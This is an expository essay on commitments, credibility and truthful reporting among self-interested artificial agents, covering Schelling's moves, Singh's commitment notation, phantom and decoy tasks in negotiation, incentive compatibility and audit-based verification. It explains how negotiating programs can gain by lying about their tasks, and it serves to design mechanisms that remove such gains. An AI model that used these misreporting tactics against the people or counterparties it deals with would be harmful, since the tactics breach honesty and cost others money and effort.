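# Binding commitments and promises among self-interested artificial agents

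## What makes a promise binding

A commitment is a restriction on an agent's own later choices that other agents can know about and that the agent cannot undo without losing something. A promise is only one agent's statement to another that it will do something the other wants. Courts, deposits and reputations turn many promises among people into commitments. Researchers in game theory, economics and computer science study how to get the same result among artificial agents. These are programs that negotiate, trade or share work with one another while each pursues its own goals or those of its principal, the person or organisation it acts for.

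In this research, a self-interested agent picks the action with the highest expected payoff, where the payoff includes everything the agent cares about. A program that buys medicine for a charity is self-interested in this sense, and it may have as much reason as any other buyer to bluff about its budget.

### Talk in a one-shot dilemma

Take two agents, A and B, that meet once. Each chooses whether to cooperate or defect without seeing what the other chooses. The game is the Prisoner's Dilemma, with A's payoff first in each cell:

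| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that puts language-model agents through games of this kind, uses the same numbers and explains them as a trade in which an agent that cooperates gives up 1 unit so that the other gains 2. If B cooperates, A gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A therefore gets 1 more by defecting whatever B does, so defection strictly dominates cooperation, in game theorists' terms. B faces the same choice, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. Of the six language models tested in one-shot dilemmas with instructions to maximise their own points, only the oldest, GPT-4o, cooperated with any regularity.

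Now suppose A sends the message "I will cooperate" before the two choose. The message is cheap talk, meaning that sending it neither changes the payoffs nor binds either agent. B defects whether or not it believes the message, because defecting gives B 3 rather than 2 if A cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if A defects. B also learns nothing about A's plans, because A wants B to cooperate in either case and would send the same message whether it planned to cooperate or defect.

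Cheap talk is sometimes useful. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Schelling (1980) describes two people who disagree about where to meet for dinner. Once they settle on a restaurant, neither gains by going to the other one, so the agreement needs no enforcement. In the dilemma, however, each agent does better by breaking the agreement when it expects the other to keep it, so words alone are not enough. The agents need what Schelling calls a move, an act that alters the game by visibly accepting a loss or risk, or by narrowing what the agent can do next.

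### Would the agent keep its word when the time came?

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, from which no agent gains by deviating alone. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, explains why this matters. If all the agents believed a prediction that was not a Nash equilibrium, at least one of them would rather do something else, so believing the prediction would undermine it. In the dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is for both agents to defect, so A and B cannot both believe in a plan to cooperate, no matter how much they discuss it.

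When agents choose in turn, there is a second test of whether a promise is binding. Suppose A chooses first, B sees A's choice before making its own, and B promises to cooperate if A does. Once A has cooperated, B gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting, so it defects. A can work this out beforehand. It expects 0 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it defects too. Reasoning from the last choice back to the first in this way is a method of looking for a subgame perfect equilibrium, which is a set of strategies that is a Nash equilibrium of the whole game and of every subgame. A subgame is the part of the game that remains from any point at which an agent must choose with full knowledge of what has happened so far, including points that nobody expects to reach.

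B's promise already fails the plain Nash test, since B gains by breaking it. The extra strictness of subgame perfection matters more for threats. Schelling describes a game in which the first mover would like an option that gives it 2 and the second mover 1. The second mover threatens to answer that option with a reply that leaves both with 0. If the first mover believes the threat, it takes its other option, which gives it 1 and is better for the second mover. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium, because the second mover never has to carry out a threat that works and so loses nothing by making it. They are not subgame perfect, because if the first mover took its preferred option anyway, the second mover would have to give up 1 unit to punish something already done.

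Myerson applies the same reasoning to a dilemma that two players face twice. One player promises to cooperate in the second round if the other cooperates now. With the payoffs above, a listener who believed this would give up 1 in the first round to gain 2 in the second. But the speaker will gain nothing by cooperating in the second round, so the listener has no reason to believe the promise. In Myerson's account, a promise or threat is credible when the behavior it describes is an equilibrium of the remaining game. Players in a long enough relationship can therefore make credible promises that they couldn't make if they met only once.

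### Promises and threats

Schelling writes that a promise is necessary "whenever an agreement leaves any incentive to cheat." If B would cooperate anyway, its announcement is merely useful information. B's promise matters only if it holds B to cooperation when B would rather defect. Similarly, a threat concerns an act that the speaker would prefer not to carry out if the occasion arose. Telling a trespasser that one will call the police is therefore a warning, because the speaker would want to call them anyway. By this standard, B's statement "if you defect, so will I" is also a warning, since B would want to defect in that case. Only the statement "if you cooperate, so will I" needs a commitment to back it.

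That other half must also be conditional. If B binds itself to cooperate whatever happens, A defects and gets 3, leaving B with 0. If B moves second and binds itself to cooperate only after A has cooperated, A gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates. Schelling concludes that only the second mover needs the power to promise when the agents move in turn, but both need it when they move simultaneously. Some threats are also useless without a promise. Schelling observes that relentless pursuit will not bring spies out of hiding unless the pursuer also promises immunity to those who come forward.

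The ability to bind oneself is therefore an asset, even though using it can hurt. Schelling points to the corporation's "right" to be sued. No company wants a lawsuit, but one that nobody could sue would find it hard to borrow money or sign a contract. In his harsher example, a kidnapper would like to let his prisoner go, and the prisoner would gladly swear never to inform on him. Both want the promise to be believed, but they may find no way to make it believable. Schelling suggests that the prisoner could commit some blackmailable act in front of the kidnapper, who could then expose him if he talked.

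Promises and threats also differ in who may cancel them. A threat loses its force if the threatened agent can talk the speaker out of it, so the speaker has to bind itself in a way that the other agent cannot undo. The agent that receives a promise, however, may release the speaker from it. Schelling proposes that a promise is better defined as a commitment that the recipient can enforce or release as it chooses, though he admits that the distinction is less clear when an irrevocable act replaces a legal obligation.

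### A record of what is owed

Computer scientists who study systems of many agents needed a way to write such obligations down. Singh, in *Commitments in multiagent systems*, reviews some twenty years of this work. In it a "social commitment" is a relation between two agents, with four parts that he writes as C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent). The debtor owes the creditor the consequent if the antecedent comes true. B's conditional promise becomes

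C(B, A, A cooperates, B cooperates).

When A cooperates, the condition is met and B owes its side outright. Singh then calls the commitment "detached". B discharges the commitment by cooperating and violates it if it never does. A, the creditor, may release B or assign the claim to someone else. B, the debtor, may delegate the duty to another agent or cancel the commitment. Each commitment also belongs to a context, such as the marketplace in which they trade, whose rules set the penalty for cancelling.

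Singh separates these public relations from agents' private intentions, using the example of an airline that sells 120 tickets for a 100-seat aircraft. The airline owes every passenger a seat, though it cannot have the goal of seating them all. It does not need that goal, because on most days enough people fail to turn up, and on the others it pays compensation and still comes out ahead on average. Because the definition leaves out intentions, an outsider can tell from what happened whether a breach occurred, without guessing at the inner workings of a program somebody else wrote.

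Singh disagrees on some of this with Cristiano Castelfranchi, who helped to establish the idea and brought social psychology into it. Castelfranchi ties commitments more closely to the agents' beliefs and goals, and holds that no commitment exists until the creditor accepts it. He worries that otherwise an agent could "commit" to harming another, which would actually be a threat. Singh replies that a merchant's offer already binds the merchant while the customer is still thinking it over, and that requiring acceptance leaves no good way to describe that interval. Singh seems to be right about offers, though Castelfranchi's worry is a good reason to keep the terms "promise" and "threat" distinct. Neither view changes the payoffs, so B still compares 3 with 2 whether or not A accepts.

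For the same reason, the record does not enforce anything. Singh acknowledges this and lets a debtor cancel at will. If the creditor dislikes that, he argues, it or the system's designers should have arranged consequences in advance. In his example, eBay might excuse a seller whose supplier's factory was destroyed by a tsunami, but revoke the credentials of one who backed out because the price had gone up. eBay can use the written commitment to identify which sellers are in breach, but their reason to comply comes from how eBay responds.

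### Two things to check, two ways to enforce

Singh's notation covers two kinds of commitment, which raise separate problems for any agent dealing with another. In a practical commitment, the debtor owes an action. In a dialectical commitment, the debtor asserts that something is true, though it may not believe it.

One worry is that an agent may misreport private information about itself, such as its costs or its strength. Game theorists call this information the agent's type. Agents that divide up tasks, for example, may misstate which tasks they have or what each one costs them. Because these reports concern facts that already exist, there may be evidence for or against them. Rules are incentive compatible if no agent gains by misreporting its type.

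The other worry is later action, as in B's promise. No document can prove what B will do tomorrow, but B can show today that it will have no reason, or no opportunity, to defect. The act itself may also be hard to see when the time comes. Schelling lists the voter who sells his vote in a secret ballot and the employee who agrees not to steal from stock. Such bargains often have to refer to something visible that stands in for the conduct. For example, the buyer pays the voter if the candidate wins, and the firm treats a certain loss of inventory as theft.

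The two worries can compound each other. Kings once sent children to a rival's court as hostages, so that they would suffer if they broke a treaty. But Schelling notes that the rival may suspect a king dislikes the daughter he sent. A seemingly strong guarantee of later action is then only as good as the rival's information about the king.

Enforcement is whatever blocks a breach or imposes a penalty greater than the gain from it. If B loses an amount *p* for defecting after it promised to cooperate, its payoff is 3 − *p* from defecting and 2 from cooperating, so it keeps the promise if *p* is greater than 1. With a smaller penalty, B still defects and ends up worse off than if it had not promised. If a breach is discovered only with probability *q*, the expected loss *q* × *p* has to exceed 1, so when the chance of discovery is one in two, the penalty must be above 2. Schelling says enforcement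 requires both an authority able to punish and an ability to discern whether punishment is called for. He points out that arms-control negotiators have often had neither.

The other way to make a promise binding is to remove the option of breaking it. Schelling's examples include a driver who goes too fast to stop in time, and two countries that agree not to use an island for military purposes and then wreck it so that neither can. An agent can also irrevocably hand the final decision to someone else who will want to carry out the commitment. This method needs no punishment afterwards, but the other side must know, before it acts, that the option is gone and that there is no other way out.

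Computer scientists similarly distinguish regulation, which steers agents by norms and sanctions, from regimentation, which prevents bad behaviour outright. Singh thinks regimentation suits a system that one engineer builds in its entirety, but objects that it violates the autonomy of independent agents. This objection is persuasive when a designer imposes the restriction on others, but weaker when an agent chooses to accept the restriction because nobody would deal with that agent otherwise.

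### What changes when the agents are programs

People cannot show their intentions to others directly. A program's owner can publish its code, so a promise might rest on what the code will do, or on another program that reads it. But other differences make a program's promise harder to trust. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, a study of agents that can commit to forgetting what they have learned, point out that other parties cannot always inspect code in full and that owners can change it after the inspection. They stress that a commitment has value only if others believe the agent will honour it.

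A counterpart with a copy of a program can test it before dealing with it, but copying also makes it harder to trust an agent that promises to delete a secret, because the agent may keep a hidden copy of itself that remembers. Schlegel and Sun argue that a promise to forget is credible only when some technology rules out such copies. Where that works, a buyer can examine a piece of information and then be reset to erase all memory of it if it decides not to buy, an assurance that people cannot offer one another.

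Memory resets and new identities especially weaken enforcement by penalty. A marketplace achieves little by revoking a cheat's credentials if the same program can return an hour later under a new name, and an agent that loses its memory cannot punish those who cheated it. Similarly, in Schelling's example, a contractor with no assets to pay damages may be unable to make a deal at all, because customers can see that they would have nothing to collect if they won a suit against him.

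The program's principal usually holds the money and can often rewrite the program. A penalty on disposable software matters only to the extent that it reaches the principal or is part of what the software maximises. A promise that the program would keep is worth little if the principal can replace the program before the promise falls due. A principal tempted to break its word can make its promise more credible by delegating the decision to an agent that will carry out the agreement, provided that the principal cannot take the decision back and the other side can tell this.

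## Why self-interested agents misreport what they know

An agent that always keeps its agreements can still cheat by lying about itself before it makes them. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains*, isolated this problem by assuming that an outside authority could enforce any deal the agents publicly agreed on. They then asked when an agent would gain by misdescribing the work it had to do. They had in mind agents such as the computers of two telephone companies that carry some of each other's traffic. Each company programs its computer to look after its own costs, and neither can dictate how the other builds its computer.

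### Dividing a delivery round

A task-oriented domain consists of a set of possible tasks, a list of agents, and a cost function *c*, which gives a single agent's cost of doing any set of tasks. Extra tasks never lower the cost, and doing nothing costs 0. Each agent could do all its own tasks alone, and no agent interferes with another, so the only reason to negotiate is that swapping tasks may save effort.

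In one such domain, two agents start the day at a post office, each with its own letters to deliver. Each wants to walk as little as possible but must return to the post office at the end. They can swap letters for free before they leave, and they can carry any number. Both know the map, but neither knows which letters the other has.

The agents announce their letters and then divide them all by a rule that both know. An agent's utility from a deal is what the deal saves it:

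utility = *c*(its own tasks) − *c*(the tasks it does under the deal).

If the two agents fail to agree, each delivers its own letters and saves nothing, so neither will accept a deal that leaves it worse off. Among the deals both would accept, the rule selects the one with the highest product of their savings, choosing at random to break ties. The mathematician John Nash proposed this solution to bargaining problems. It favours deals that benefit both agents, since savings of 3 and 3 have a product of 9, while savings of 6 and 0 have a product of 0.

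Suppose A and B both have letters for the same two addresses. The near address is 1 unit from the post office and the far one is 2 units away in another direction. The round trips are 2 and 4 units long, so either agent would walk 6 units alone. If they split the addresses, the agent that goes to the near one saves 4 units and the other saves 2. Nothing distinguishes the agents, so the rule assigns the addresses at random and each agent expects to save 3 units.

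Now A claims to have another letter, for a remote address 3 units beyond the near one. The trip to the remote address and back would be 8 units, so A's own round appears to be 12 units long. B could deliver its own letters by walking 6 units, so it would never agree to walk 8. A must therefore take the road to the remote address, and it can deliver B's letter to the near address on the way. B goes to the far address.

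| | A walks | A saves | B saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both report honestly | 2 or 4, at random | 3 on average | 3 on average |
| A invents a letter | 2 | 4 | 2 |

A appears to walk 8 out of a round of 12, but it actually turns back at the near address. B cannot detect this because the deal leaves the imaginary letter with A.

### Hidden, phantom and decoy tasks

Zlotkin and Rosenschein call A's invention a phantom task, meaning one that does not exist and that the liar cannot produce. An agent can also hide a real task, or announce a decoy task, which does not exist yet but which the agent can create if anyone asks for it, such as a letter that a postman could write himself.

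A can also gain by hiding a letter on the same map. If A admits only to its letter for the far address, its round appears to have a length of 4, so it would seem to save nothing by going there. Both agents appear to gain only if B goes to the far address and A goes to the near one, where A also delivers its hidden letter. A again saves 4 instead of the 3 it could expect from being honest.

B can expose a phantom letter if the deal requires A to hand it over, since A will have nothing to give. A hidden letter is never part of the deal, and A can write a decoy whenever one is needed. Checking afterwards therefore catches only phantoms, and only under deals that might transfer them between the agents.

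This is one reason to consider deals with a lottery. A pure deal, like those above, simply splits the tasks. In a mixed deal, the agents make two piles and a weighted lottery decides who takes which. An all-or-nothing deal is a mixed deal in which one pile contains everything, so that one agent does all the work and the other stays at home. If A's own tasks cost *a*, B's cost *b*, and the combined set costs *u*, the product rule gives each agent an expected saving of (*a* + *b* − *u*)/2. Under an all-or-nothing deal, A does all the work with probability

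(*u* + *a* − *b*) / 2*u*.

With honest reports on the map above, *a*, *b* and *u* are all 6. Each agent does the whole round with probability 1/2 and expects to save 3. If A invents the letter for the remote address, *a* and *u* rise to 12, and the probability that A must do everything rises to 3/4. A's real round is still only 6, so its expected saving falls to 1.5. There is also a 1/4 chance that B draws the whole round and asks for a letter that A does not have. Hiding the near letter no longer benefits A either. A then does the round with probability 1/3, but if B does it instead, A must still go out to deliver the hidden letter, so its expected saving is about 2.67.

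### A decoy that pays

An agent can still benefit from a decoy under this arrangement. In another of Zlotkin and Rosenschein's examples, A must travel 6 units to deliver its letters, B must travel 4, and a single round delivering both sets takes 7. Under an all-or-nothing deal with honest reports, each agent expects to save 1.5 units. A then reports a decoy letter for an address it would pass on its own round. The decoy doesn't lengthen that round, but a route that also serves B's addresses needs a detour of 2 units to reach it, so the combined round appears to take 9.

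The probability that A does the round falls from 9/14 to 11/18. If A draws the round, it skips the decoy and walks 7. If B draws it, A writes the decoy letter and B walks 9. A's expected saving rises from 1.5 to 1.72, and B's falls from 1.5 to 0.5. A gains far less than B loses because the decoy adds walking that serves no purpose.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein prove that if A knows only that its own tasks take more work than B's, it can still generate a decoy that may help it and will never hurt it. A invents letters for addresses along its own route, without knowing which addresses B has to visit.

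### Which lies pay where

Whether an agent can gain by lying depends on how the costs of tasks combine. A domain is subadditive if doing two sets of tasks together never costs more than doing them separately, or *c*(X ∪ Y) ≤ *c*(X) + *c*(Y). Postal rounds are subadditive on any map, because an agent can always walk one round and then the other.

A domain is concave if extra tasks never add more to a larger set than to a smaller set contained in it. Postal rounds on a map without loops are concave, and so are queries to a shared database. The decoy example is not concave, because the invented letter adds 0 to A's round and 2 to the combined one. A domain is modular if *c*(X ∪ Y) = *c*(X) + *c*(Y) − *c*(X ∩ Y), so that combining two sets saves only the repetition of tasks they share. For example, the domain is modular when two agents send faxes and pay once for each connection. Every modular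 domain is concave, and every concave domain is subadditive.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein's results for two agents come out as follows. Each cell lists the lies that pay in at least some encounters:

| | Subadditive | Concave | Modular |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pure deals** | hidden, phantom, decoy | hidden, phantom, decoy | hidden |
| **Mixed deals** | hidden, decoy; phantom unless penalised | hidden | hidden |
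| **All-or-nothing deals** | decoy; phantom unless penalised | none | none |

In a concave domain, designers can remove every reason to lie, including by combining different lies, if they allow only all-or-nothing deals. This restriction doesn't reduce the agents' expected savings, because in these domains some all-or-nothing deal always satisfies the product rule. But it makes the outcome riskier, which matters to a principal that cares about more than the average.

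A wider choice of deals can make honesty harder to sustain. In one modular example, each agent needs 10 units of travel to deliver its own letters, and the combined set takes 12, so honest agents save 4 units each. Suppose A hides a letter for an address that B also has to visit. Under one mixed deal that the rule might select, A has a 3/4 chance of drawing a small pile that includes that address, and its true expected saving is 4.5 units. Under the all-or-nothing deal, A would expect to save only about 3.83 units, less than if it had been honest.

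On maps with loops, decoys still benefit the liar under all three kinds of deal. Phantoms stop helping the liar under lotteries only if the penalty for a discovered lie is high enough.

The task-oriented results also depend on agents not interfering with each other. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1991), in *Incomplete Information and Deception in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, had already found profitable lies among agents that rearrange blocks, where goals can conflict. They later treated actions with side effects more generally in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, as when one spouse takes the only car, leaving the other without one. They also considered two cars at a crossing, where each driver can tell from the lanes where the other wants to go, but not how much getting there is worth to the other. They compared two rules for agents that announce these private worths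 and found the stricter one more stable and the more tolerant one more efficient.

### Rules that make honesty the best policy

The economist Leonid Hurwicz gave this problem its general form in 1972, when, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007) recounts, he introduced the notion of incentive compatibility, the requirement that no agent gain by misreporting its type. Let U(*r*, *t*) be the expected payoff of an agent whose true type is *t* and which reports *r*, when the others report honestly. The condition is

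U(*t*, *t*) ≥ U(*r*, *t*) for every type *t* and every report *r*.

A rule is incentive compatible if honest reporting is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by lying when the others are honest. A stronger version requires honesty to be each agent's best choice whatever the others report. Both versions are easy to satisfy if the outcome doesn't matter. For example, a rule that ignores all reports and tells each agent to deliver its own letters is incentive compatible but useless. It is harder to find a rule that produces both honest reports and good outcomes.

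According to the revelation principle, if agents reach a result in an equilibrium of any procedure of offers, bids and counter-offers, a designer can reach the same result by asking them for their types directly, under a rule that makes honesty an equilibrium. To find out what is possible, a designer therefore only needs to examine rules of this kind.

*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) illustrates the principle with a buyer and a seller who each name a price. If the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the average of the two. Suppose each one's value for the object is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. In one equilibrium, the seller asks for two thirds of its value plus 25, and the buyer offers two thirds of its value plus 8.33. A seller with a value of 30 overstates it by asking for 45, a buyer with a value of 60 understates it by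 offering 48.33, and they trade at 46.67.

Suppose a coordinator instead asks both agents for their true values in confidence, works out the prices they would have named, and carries out the resulting trade. The seller reports 30, the buyer reports 60, and the price is again 46.67. Neither gains by lying, because the coordinator already shades their prices for them. If the seller could do better by reporting 35, it could also have done better in the original game by naming the price a seller with a value of 35 would name, so its strategy there would not have been an equilibrium.

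The argument depends on the coordinator doing what it announced. Once the buyer has reported 60, a coordinator that favours the seller could set the price at 59. A buyer that expects this will not report 60, so honest reporting is no longer equivalent to ordinary bargaining. The principle therefore assumes that something binds the designer to the announced rule, which is itself a promise. Zlotkin and Rosenschein also caution that a direct rule, though simple for the agents to use, may itself be complicated.

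### A buyer, a seller and an impossibility

The revelation principle is also a way to prove that something cannot be done. If no honest direct rule achieves a result, no other procedure achieves it in equilibrium either. Myerson and Satterthwaite used this to test four requirements for a trade between one seller, who owns a single object, and one buyer:

- The rule is efficient: the object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, and only then.
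- It is voluntary: each trader, knowing its own value, expects to do at least as well as by staying away.
- It needs no subsidy from outside.
- It is incentive compatible.

They proved that no rule meets all four. The theorem applies when the two values are independent, each has positive probability density throughout some interval, and the two intervals overlap. The traders must also be risk neutral, meaning they care only about expected gains.

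The example with values from 0 to 100 shows why there isn't enough money. Under an efficient rule, a buyer with a value of 60 gets the object with probability 0.6. A buyer with a value of 61 could report 60, get the object just as often, and gain 1 more each time it did. To make it report honestly, the rule must leave it about 0.6 better off than the buyer with a value of 60. These steps add up from 0, so a buyer with value *v* must expect a gain of at least *v*²/200, which is 18 for a value of 60 and averages 16.67 over all buyers. The same reasoning gives sellers an average of 16.67.

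The traders must therefore receive a total of 33.33 on average, but trade creates only 16.67 on average, counting the cases in which they should not trade. An outsider would have to supply the other 16.67.

Allowing the traders to lie does not help, because the revelation principle also covers procedures in which they misreport their prices. The designer has to give up one of the other requirements or accept fewer trades. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes two well-known choices. Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rules keep honesty and efficiency but run a deficit. With one buyer and one seller, such a rule can charge the buyer the seller's reported value and pay the seller the buyer's, so that neither can improve its own price by lying. If the seller's value is 30 and the buyer's is 60, the buyer pays 30 and the seller receives 60, so somebody else must provide the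 other 30. The economist Preston McAfee's rule balances the budget and gives up at most one trade, the least valuable one. That loss is small in a market with many traders, but with a single buyer and seller it can eliminate the only trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite mention another type of rule, which is efficient and needs no subsidy but leaves some traders expecting a loss, so they would have to be forced to take part.

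If trade must be voluntary and unsubsidised, the best rule in the example lets the object change hands only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 25. The price-naming game above achieves this. About 44 per cent of the worthwhile trades are lost, but they are the least valuable ones, so the traders still get about 84 per cent of the possible gains. That share can be lower for other distributions of values. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best rule always secures at least half of the possible gains, and that no higher guarantee holds for all distributions. Earlier work had shown only that the worst case was between 31.7 and 73.6 per cent.

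The theorem's result can fail when its conditions are not met. In an example from Myerson and Satterthwaite, the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, with equal chances. A fixed price of 2 meets all four requirements, because a seller with a value of 1 and a buyer with a value of 3 both gain from trading, and no other pair should trade. But if the seller can have any value from 1 to 4 and the buyer any value from 0 to 3, however unlikely some of those values are, no rule can meet all four requirements.

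Rules alone cannot always remove the incentive to lie without causing a loss elsewhere. Restricting which deals are allowed is enough for two agents that share deliveries on a map without loops. But when two programs haggle over a price, usually no protocol solves the problem unless they can prove to each other what the item is worth to them or face a penalty when a lie is discovered.

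## Checking reports: audits, evidence and penalties

A designer that can check reports can often make honesty pay where restrictions on deals and prices cannot. Suppose an agent gains *g* by lying. The designer checks its report with probability *p*, and a check always reveals the truth. An exposed liar loses its gain and pays a fine *F*. The lie therefore brings in *g* with probability 1 − *p* and costs *F* with probability *p*, so the agent does at least as well by being honest when

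(1 − *p*)*g* − *pF* ≤ 0, or *p* ≥ *g*/(*g* + *F*).

If *g* is 10 and *F* is 40, the designer needs to check only one report in five, since 10/50 = 0.2. With a fine of 10, it must check half of them. With no fine, it must check every report (*p* = 1), because an agent that only has to return its gain when caught loses nothing by trying. If each check costs the designer 5, the average cost per report is 1 with a fine of 40, 2.5 with a fine of 10, and 5 with no fine.

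A fine of 990 would let the designer check just one report in a hundred, but only if the agent has 990 to lose. Large fines also hurt honest agents if checks can wrongly condemn them. Suppose the fine is 40 and one in ten checks on honest agents wrongly condemns them. The designer then has to check about 22 per cent of reports, and honest agents pay an average of 0.87 each in undeserved fines.

### Debt as a way to save on checks

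Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, trace the study of costly checks in economics to a model Robert Townsend published in 1979. Economists call the problem costly state verification. In a simple version, a lender finances a project whose revenue only the borrower can see, but the lender can pay to find out what it was.

Suppose the lender decides in advance which reports it will check, and always checks those. All unchecked reports must then lead to the same repayment, or the borrower would choose the one with the lowest. The lender must check any report that entitles the borrower to pay less. To keep such reports rare, the lender sets the standard repayment as low as it can and compensates by taking everything from a borrower that cannot meet it. The result looks like ordinary debt, in which the borrower either repays a fixed sum or declares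 that it cannot, and the lender then inspects the books and takes whatever the borrower has.

For example, suppose revenue is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 and an inspection costs 10. If the fixed repayment is 40, the borrower pays it in 60 per cent of cases. In the other 40 per cent, the lender inspects and collects 20 on average. Across all cases, it receives an average of 32, spends 4 on inspections and keeps 28. If the lender instead took a percentage of the revenue, it would have to inspect every time. To keep 28, it would need a share of 76 per cent, and the borrower's average income would fall from 18 to 12. This comparison assumes that both parties care only about averages and that the borrower cannot pay more than the project earned.

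Kim Border and Joel Sobel in 1987, and Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png in 1989, showed that lenders or tax authorities can do better by checking at random. Suppose a project earns either 100 or 20, and the borrower owes 40 after a success and nothing after a failure. A successful borrower that reports failure saves 40. If a check exposes the lie, the lender takes all 100, including the 60 that an honest borrower would have kept. The audit condition with *g* = 40 and *F* = 60 gives *p* = 0.4, so the lender needs to check only four in ten reports of failure.

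Both pairs of economists also found that it can be useful to reward agents when a check confirms their reports. In the example, the lender could charge 20 after a reported failure and return the money if a check confirms the report. A liar who escapes a check then keeps 80 rather than 100, so the lender needs to check only a quarter of the reported failures. Honest borrowers whose projects fail pay 15 on average, because some of them get the refund. If the lender instead charged 15 for every reported failure, with no refund, it would have to check 29 per cent of the reports, because liars would also benefit from the lower charge.

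### The favored-agent mechanism

Many bodies that hand out something valuable cannot use payments in this way. A funding agency, for example, does not charge researchers for grants. Ben-Porath and colleagues consider a designer with a single object and several agents that all want it. An agent's type *t* is the value to the designer of giving that agent the object, which may be unrelated to the object's value to the agent. The designer can learn an agent's type at a cost *c*, which may differ between agents. It cannot charge or fine agents, so the only penalty for lying is losing the object.

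The best rule for the designer is what Ben-Porath and colleagues call a favored-agent mechanism:

1. The designer announces a favored agent and a threshold.
2. Each agent reports its type, and the designer subtracts the cost of checking that agent, which leaves a net value of *t* − *c*.
3. If all the agents other than the favored one have net values below the threshold, the favored agent gets the object and the designer checks nobody.
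4. If any of them is above the threshold, the designer checks the agent with the highest net value, which may be the favored agent. That agent gets the object if its report was true. Otherwise the object goes to someone else.

To choose the favored agent and the threshold, the designer works out a number *t*\* for each agent from the equation

E(*t*) = E(max{*t*, *t*\*}) − *c*,

where E stands for the average over the agent's possible types. It favors the agent with the highest *t*\* − *c* and uses that difference as the threshold. Suppose there are three agents, A, B and C, whose types are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The equation then reduces to *t*\*²/200 = *c*.

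| | Cost of a check, *c* | *t*\* | *t*\* − *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 18 | 60 | 42 |
| **B** | 8 | 40 | 32 |
| **C** | 2 | 20 | 18 |

A is therefore the favored agent, and the threshold is 42. When the best net value among B and C is exactly 42, the designer is indifferent between giving A the object unchecked and considering A's report alongside the others. Giving A the object unchecked yields 50 on average. If the designer considers A's report instead, A wins only when its type is above 60. This happens in 40 per cent of cases and yields an average of 80 − 18 = 62. In the other 60 per cent the designer gets 42, so the overall average is again 50.

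Three sets of reports show how the rule works:

| A, B and C report | Their net values | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 45, 30 | −8, 37, 28 | A gets the object without a check |
| 75, 70, 65 | 57, 62, 63 | The designer checks C, which gets the object |
| 90, 70, 30 | 72, 62, 28 | The designer checks A, which gets the object |

In the first case the designer gets a value of 10, though B was worth 45. In the second, it passes over A and B because C is so easy to check. It checks nothing in the 22 per cent of cases where B's type is below 50 and C's is below 44.

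No agent gains by lying. If B and C are both below the threshold, A gets the object whatever it reports. In all other cases, an agent can win only by passing a check, so a lie cannot win. Lying doesn't help even an agent that already knows what the others will report. Erlanson and Kleiner (2019), in *A Note on Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, show that the designer loses nothing by requiring this robustness. For any rule in this setting that makes honesty best on average, they construct another that makes honesty best whatever the others' types are, with the same expected checking costs and the same chances of winning. They add that this equivalence fails when checks are imperfect.

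Being favored is always at least as good for an agent as not being favored, but a favored agent may still rarely win. In one example from Ben-Porath and colleagues, it gets the object only slightly more than 1 per cent of the time, because its rival nearly always exceeds the threshold and costs almost nothing to check. An agent can become favored by being hard to check. If B could raise the cost of checking it from 8 to more than 18, perhaps by keeping disorderly records, it would replace A as the favored agent. Ben-Porath and colleagues acknowledge that a designer may need to depart from the mechanism when agents can influence these costs.

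They also work out what happens when the designer can fine liars, assuming that the object is worth 1 to every agent. Checks that were certain now happen with probability 1/(1 + *F*), which is the audit condition with *g* = 1. The designer chooses the favored agent and the threshold as if each check cost *c*/(1 + *F*). With a fine of 3, the costs in the example fall to 4.5, 2 and 0.5, and the threshold drops from 42 to 25.5. A then wins by default in only about 7 per cent of cases. Agents with less to lose from a fine are in effect more expensive to check, so they are more likely to be favored.

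Honesty is easier to undermine when the designer can make only a fixed number of checks. *Optimal allocations with capacity constrained verification* (Erlanson and Kleiner, 2024) studies a designer with more objects to give away than it can make checks, such as a government that issues work permits to skilled immigrants. If the permits went to the applicants with the best reports, a poorly qualified applicant would get nothing by being honest, but might get a permit by lying and escaping a check. The best rule therefore leaves some permits for a lottery, so that weak applicants have as good a chance by being honest as by lying. But an applicant that discovered how many strong rivals it had might realise that no permits would be left for the lottery, and would then prefer to lie. The rule is therefore risky if agents can find out about each other before they report.

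### When the truth comes out after the award

Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, in *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, consider a designer that observes the winner's true type at no cost after awarding a prize, but can then destroy only a fraction of the prize's value to the winner. For example, a college may learn how able a scholarship winner is only after the student has spent some of the money. The fraction can also represent the probability that the designer discovers the truth, or that a court lets it take the prize back.

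Suppose the designer can punish exaggeration by destroying 60 per cent of the prize's value. If the prize goes to whoever makes the highest claim, an agent with a low value has almost no chance of winning honestly. It therefore exaggerates, since it would still keep 40 per cent of the value if it won. Agents with middling values must then exaggerate too, until everyone makes the highest possible claim and the designer is in effect choosing a winner at random.

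To prevent this, the designer has to give weak agents a reasonable chance of winning honestly. Let *L* be the chance of winning for an honest agent of the lowest type, and *H* the highest chance that any report brings. If the designer can destroy a fraction *d* of the prize, honesty requires

*L* ≥ (1 − *d*)*H*.

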